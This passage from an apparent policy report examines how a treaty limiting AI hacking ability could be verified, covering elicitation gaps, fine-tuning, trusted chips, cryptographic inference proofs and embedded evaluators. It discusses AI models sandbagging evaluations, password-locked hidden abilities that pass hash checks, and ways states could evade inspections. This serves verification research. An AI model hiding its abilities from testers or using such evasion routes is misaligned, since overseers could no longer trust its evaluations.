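Even if inspectors measured a model perfectly, the result would go out of date. People may later train the model further or, without changing its weights, build better tools for it or let it use more computation. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* warns that a new technique discovered after a model's release may show that the developer released it without enough protection.

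Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, measured how little computing power this can take. With the equivalent of one advanced AI chip running for eight hours, and without outside help, they raised an agent's performance on a set of hacking exercises by more than 40% relative to its starting score. The same relative improvement would raise a model that scored 8% under the cyber treaty to about 11%, which is over the limit.

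A state could exploit this by stopping training just short of the limit, passing the inspection and finishing the training after the inspectors leave. Compute accounting would not catch a job of eight chip-hours, because inspectors looking for large training runs have to ignore millions of jobs that size. It might catch a longer effort, so hardware checks would at least limit how much a model could improve between inspections.

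Testing again at regular intervals, and whenever a better elicitation method appears, works for models that a state keeps under its control. If a developer has published the weights, a later test can reveal an ability that earlier tests missed, but nobody can recall the copies. The parties would therefore have to judge before release which abilities future tools might draw out.

### What testers can do about it

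The best available remedy for sandbagging is fine-tuning, which here means training the model a little further on the kind of task in the test. In Taylor and colleagues' contest, a single worked example restored every sandbagging model to full performance, but training on other kinds of task did not work. Fine-tuning also sometimes raised the scores of models that were not sandbagging, which made it less useful for identifying those that were. A tested state might then say that the inspectors had taught its model the forbidden ability. That complaint would be weak after one example and stronger after 10,000, so the treaty should state how much training the inspectors may do. It would also have to give them the access that training requires, which a rival may refuse.

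Taylor and colleagues caution that the models in their contest may have been easier to restore than a model that hides its abilities for reasons of its own. Barnett and Thiergart see a more fundamental limit. Fine-tuning may recover abilities for which people can supply training data, such as finding known kinds of software flaw, but it cannot recover abilities that humans lack, because people cannot write examples of, say, an attack that nobody has thought of.

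This objection is weaker for hacking, where success is easy to check, so inspectors can train a model by rewarding success without showing it how to succeed. But if the model never succeeds, either because it can't or because it is hiding the ability, inspectors have nothing to reward.

Another remedy is a safety margin. The cyber treaty's limit is 10%, but a score of 3% might trigger a closer inspection and a score of 5% might require the state to stop using the model. The margin has to exceed the elicitation gap, however. Starace found gaps of 14 to 28 points for one model. Those figures come from different tasks, but they are larger than the whole 10% limit, so a margin in the score alone may not be enough.

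The parties could instead build the margin into the difficulty of the tasks by treating success on easier networks as a warning. Several AI companies' safety policies rely on a similar idea, but Barnett and Thiergart doubt that it is dependable. The gap between the easier ability and the dangerous one may be smaller than expected, so a model could cross it between two tests. Both abilities may also appear at once, for example because someone finds a better elicitation method. Among AISI's cyber ranges, models beat the first easy network months before they beat Zero Energy. That gave some warning, but not much for governments that might need to negotiate a response. A wider margin would give more time but would also forbid many models that pose no danger.

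A different reply is that testers only need to find what people who might plausibly misuse a model could get it to do, not everything it could ever do. DeepMind's paper sets roughly this standard. Barnett and Thiergart accept it in principle for misuse, though they think current evaluations fall short. Testers can have advantages over attackers, such as permission to fine-tune the model and access to a version without safety training. They lose these advantages if someone steals or publishes the weights, because attackers can then do everything the testers did.

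This standard would suit an agreement in which states promise not to release models that would help terrorists or criminal gangs. It suits the cyber treaty much less well, because the state being tested is also the one likely to misuse the model. That state has the weights, the engineers who built the model, and as much time and computation as it wants to use. The verifying state could rely on a clean result only if its inspectors could get at least as much out of the model during a visit as the developers could before the next one.

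The standard of outperforming every human misuser at elicitation also fails if the states mainly fear that a model will act against its developers' wishes. Barnett and Thiergart point out that such a model might use abilities that no human had managed to elicit.

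## Whether the right model can be tested without exposing secrets

Inspectors can use fine-tuning to recover a hidden ability only if the tested state allows it, and few governments would want a rival's specialists retraining their best model. The states would also have to meet Scher and Thiergart's conditions that the tested model is the one in use and that both sides can keep their secrets, which is harder when inspectors have deep access to the model.

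Harack and colleagues call the general problem a transparency-security tradeoff. If the verifying state took home a copy of the weights, it would know exactly what it was testing and could keep testing for months, but it would also gain the model's capabilities, including any hacking ability the treaty limits.

### What testers gain from deeper access

Each further level of access makes the test more informative and costs the tested state more.

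| What testers get | What it adds to the test | What the tested state risks |
|---|---|---|
| The public interface | They can send prompts and run the model as an agent | Little beyond what any customer sees |
| A version without safety training, plus its written reasoning | Refusals no longer mask abilities, and testers can look for signs of holding back | Rivals can train their own models on the reasoning |
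| Permission to fine-tune | They can restore abilities that the model hides | Rivals learn how quickly the model picks up new skills |
| The weights | They can study the model's internal activity | Theft of the model |
| Training records and staff | They can check how the model came about and whether stronger versions exist | Theft of the methods behind the next model |

Companies have already given some of this access to outsiders they trust. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access to their most capable internal models and the models' unedited reasoning.

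Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a model's final version could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo was writing about companies, but the cyber treaty has the same gap. The treaty forbids running a dangerous model at all, so inspectors who see only finished models would miss any use inside the laboratory before release.

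How much a test leaks depends on what information leaves the test site. A pass or fail for each of 120 networks is 120 bits, which is too little to rebuild a model from. Full transcripts, at a million tokens per attempt, would come to roughly half a gigabyte. If the weights take up a terabyte, that is less than a thousandth of their size, but a rival could train its own model on the transcripts and learn from them how the tested model attacks. The verifying state still has good reason to want the transcripts, because they can reveal flaws in the test. Glazunov and Brand discovered that their prompt was missing a sentence by reading the attempts.

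Even a single pass or fail result can be sensitive. In an example from Harack and colleagues, the verifying state tests whether a model recognises a particular camouflage pattern, and so learns about a weakness in the other side's military. In the cyber treaty, a mock network might contain a software flaw that only one side's hackers are supposed to know about. If the model exploits it, the verifying state learns that the other side probably knows about it too.

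The tested state will want to inspect the test before it runs, but the more it sees, the more easily it can prepare a model to pass. Harack and colleagues suggest that assessors from neutral states might be allowed to see more than the rivals would show each other, and that states could build public tools for checking private tests. They also consider letting the tested state refuse a test, with the risk that other states treat refusing a plainly harmless one as a breach. They do not claim to have a robust solution.

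### Matching the tested model to the one in use

Scher and Thiergart's main remedy is a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a chip that runs only approved code, keeps its data hidden and can prove what it ran. Under the cyber treaty, it would work roughly like this:

1. Both states check and approve the code that runs the model and the code that runs the test.
2. The tested state loads its weights into the protected environment and the verifying state loads its test. Neither can read what the other has loaded.
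3. The chip computes a hash of the weights and the code that runs them. A hash is a short string that acts as a fingerprint. Changing a single weight produces a different string, and nobody can work backwards from the string to the weights.
4. The chip signs the hash with a private key stored inside it, which shows that the hash came from that chip.
5. Chips in the tested state's data centres later do the same for the model they are running, and an inspector compares the two hashes.

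Scher and Thiergart considered this nearly solved in theory for basic evaluations. In 2024 they rated the feasibility of proving a match as medium and estimated that it would take one to four years. Their doubts were about the hardware. The protected mode on Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, then worked on only one chip at a time, while large models run across many. Nvidia had not designed it to withstand advanced physical attacks, and they thought AI chips had undergone too little real-world testing for anyone to be confident in their security. If existing chips have unfixable flaws, they wrote, even these simple guarantees could take multiple years.

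A treaty makes those doubts more serious, because the tested state owns the building where the chips are kept. It can take a chip apart in secret, and if it extracts the private key, it can sign any hash. Harack and colleagues say that unrestricted physical access by a competent state undermines all governance that relies on hardware. They suggest monitoring chips from the factory to the data centre, which would make such an attack harder but not impossible.

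Developers often change a model between outside testing and release, and after any change the released model no longer matches the tested one. Scher and Thiergart propose a secure record of changes, which could show that the two differ only slightly, but the parties would then have to decide how much change is too much. Even brief further training may matter. In Taylor and colleagues' contest, training on a single worked example restored the sandbagging models to full performance.

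Some of the progress since 2024 has come from cryptography. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, a system that lets a developer commit to a model and then prove that each response came from it, without revealing anything about the weights. Anthropic says it could help verify limits on the pace of AI development. It also avoids the worry about tampered chips, because a verifier can check some cryptographic proofs without trusting the system that produced them, as Harack and colleagues note.

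FlashProve is a prototype, but it works on large models. Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, reports that it produces proofs for a model with 400 billion parameters at 110 tokens a second on one H100. At that rate, one chip could prove 120 attempts of a million tokens each in about 13 days, a trivial amount of computing for a treaty. Proving every reply in everyday use would be much less practical, since Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times the normal computation. Inspectors could instead demand proofs for a random one in every thousand replies, which would add less than 10% to the normal computation.

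Researchers in both the United States and China have shown interest in proofs of this kind. An article in Lawfare argues that privacy-preserving computation would let the two countries verify each other's compliance without revealing their secrets. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, which appears on a Tsinghua University site, Dong likewise points out that cryptography can prove that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data.

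That optimism is justified for keeping the weights secret, but less so for keeping the test secret. With a proof system like FlashProve, the tested state runs the model itself, so it sees every question. It has already committed to a model and could not swap it afterwards, but it could prepare its next model for those questions. The verifying state would need fresh networks for every round, or have to go back to trusting a chip to hide them.

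### Inspectors, neutral sites and public interfaces

If the states can't trust the chips, they could test the model in a data centre where both sides think a leak is very unlikely. Scher and Thiergart see this as a better setting for fine-tuning and for studying a model's internals. A trusted execution environment could in theory support such open-ended work, but the states would have to specify in advance what code the testers may run and what they may see. However, the tested state might bring the wrong model to the data centre. Comparing hashes would help here too, although at least one hash would have to come from chips on the tested state's own premises.

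Inspectors could also visit the developer and watch its staff run the test. That is better than accepting a state's own report, which Scher and Thiergart say provides very little confidence by itself. But inspectors who see enough to confirm that the model is the right one may also see enough to steal secrets. Scher and Thiergart speculate that states might jointly build an "evaluations bot", an AI system that both sides trust to fine-tune and test a model in place of human inspectors. Each side would have to make sure the other had not tampered with the bot.

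MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes network taps that would copy the data travelling between machines and send the copies to a separate auditing environment. Controls on where information can travel would remove the need for chips that both sides trust. This moves much of the trust from the AI chips to the taps and the auditing environment, which are probably easier to inspect.

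The easiest check is to repeat the tests through a model's public interface. If the scores are close to those from the inspection, the deployed model is more likely to be the one that was inspected. But two different models can have similar scores, and a cyber model that an intelligence agency keeps to itself has no public interface.

### Models that nobody declared

A matching hash shows that two models are the same, but not that the tested state has no other model. A state could submit a harmless model, run it openly in every data centre the inspectors visit, and keep a model with stronger attack capabilities somewhere else. Harack and colleagues describe this burden of proving a negative, and better testing of the declared model does not reduce it.

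Tracking chips would narrow the search for places where an undeclared model could run. Scher and Thiergart list intelligence work, whistleblowers and interviews with staff as other ways to find one. They expect powerful models that a state deploys widely to be fairly easy to notice, for example through their effects on the economy. However, they say that use for AI development or cyber operations may be hard to detect, so the cyber treaty would have to find models in one of the uses where they are easiest to hide.

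A different treaty might avoid much of this difficulty. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) gives the example of states checking that powerful models are widely deployed only after an evaluation has found the risks manageable. Under that rule, states could keep untested models in the laboratory, and wide deployment would be hard to hide. States would mainly need to confirm that the deployed model is the one that was tested, which hashing does well.

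A model can also behave differently after a test even when its hash still matches. Harack and colleagues describe a model whose dangerous abilities appear only when someone enters a password known to its developer. The weights are identical during the test and afterwards, so the hashes match. They say it is unclear whether even skilled people with full access to the model could reliably discover such a password lock.

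Combining models raises a similar problem. One model might be good at finding flaws and another at exploiting them, and each might stay below the 10% limit while the pair exceeds it. Inspectors could test combinations, but 20 declared models make 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. Harack and colleagues suggest strict declarations of how data and control pass between models, but acknowledge that it is unclear how tests would catch this evasion.

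They are also pessimistic about detecting distillation. A state might have to show where all its training data came from, and checking this could mean tracking the outputs of every large model, which they call a gargantuan and probably infeasible task. They think it is more practical to assume that developers will distil models and to set the limits accordingly.

### What companies allow today

The closest thing to a treaty inspection is the recent practice of letting outside evaluators work inside AI companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR. Anthropic said it could not publish all safety-relevant information, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so it would let outsiders see the information and report their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access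 to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment and workspace. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require redactions.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on that material. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers. A tested state would have the same reason to withhold evidence from a rival, which would leave the verifying state with a conclusion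 it could not check.

OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six Apollo staff will spend four months at OpenAI, with limited access and a right to explain the limits publicly. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its team will spend six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's own alignment evaluations.

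OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot programme much more restrictive. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that the programme fell short of the pledge. A company that wanted credit for openness still limited what friendly outsiders could see, so a government seems unlikely to offer more to a rival.

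These arrangements show that outsiders can work inside a leading laboratory under agreed rules. They are weaker evidence that this would work between rival states, because the companies chose their evaluators and agreed to the terms voluntarily. The Apollo and Transluce projects also study how models tend to behave, while the cyber treaty concerns what models can do. The US government reached its own testing agreements with AI developers in May 2026, but its leverage over companies that do business in the United States would not extend to a Chinese laboratory.

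Assessors' loyalty is a further difficulty. OpenAI's protocols include conflict disclosures and cool-off periods, which can help when an assessor might later work for a competitor. They would do little about a government inspector whose job is to report to a rival government.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes a scale of "AI Assurance Levels" to standardise what different audits can and cannot establish. A treaty could similarly state what the verifying state may infer from each level of access. A clean result from testing through a public interface would then count for less than one from a team that had fine-tuned the model.

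### Models that anyone can download

When a developer publishes a model's weights, a foreign government can test the model without asking the developer. In September 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation published an evaluation that found three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek lagged behind American ones. Its testers could run the models on their own machines, fine-tune them and keep the test questions secret. They did not need proof that they had the right weights, because they were testing the published ones.

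Access does not guarantee a good test, however. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said of the METR arrangement that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter too. Publishing a model also does not show what other models its developer has. China or the United States could publish a model that complies with the cyber treaty and keep a stronger one private.

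### Combining the methods

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a Safe AI Forum paper, describes three complementary approaches to verification: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. Inspectors and embedded evaluators seem to fit under oversight, FlashProve under proof, and trusted chips or network taps under infrastructure. Shih and colleagues say the mechanisms vary in maturity, and that finding arrangements both countries can accept will take more research and testing, involving public authorities and industry. They also discuss how the two countries could develop verification tools they both trust. That would matter for the cyber treaty, because neither state would want to rely on a chip or proof system that only the other had examined.

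A second verification method helps most if it can detect what the first one misses. Hash comparisons, cryptographic proofs and inspections of declared data centres would all miss a model running at a secret site, but chip tracking or a whistleblower might reveal it.
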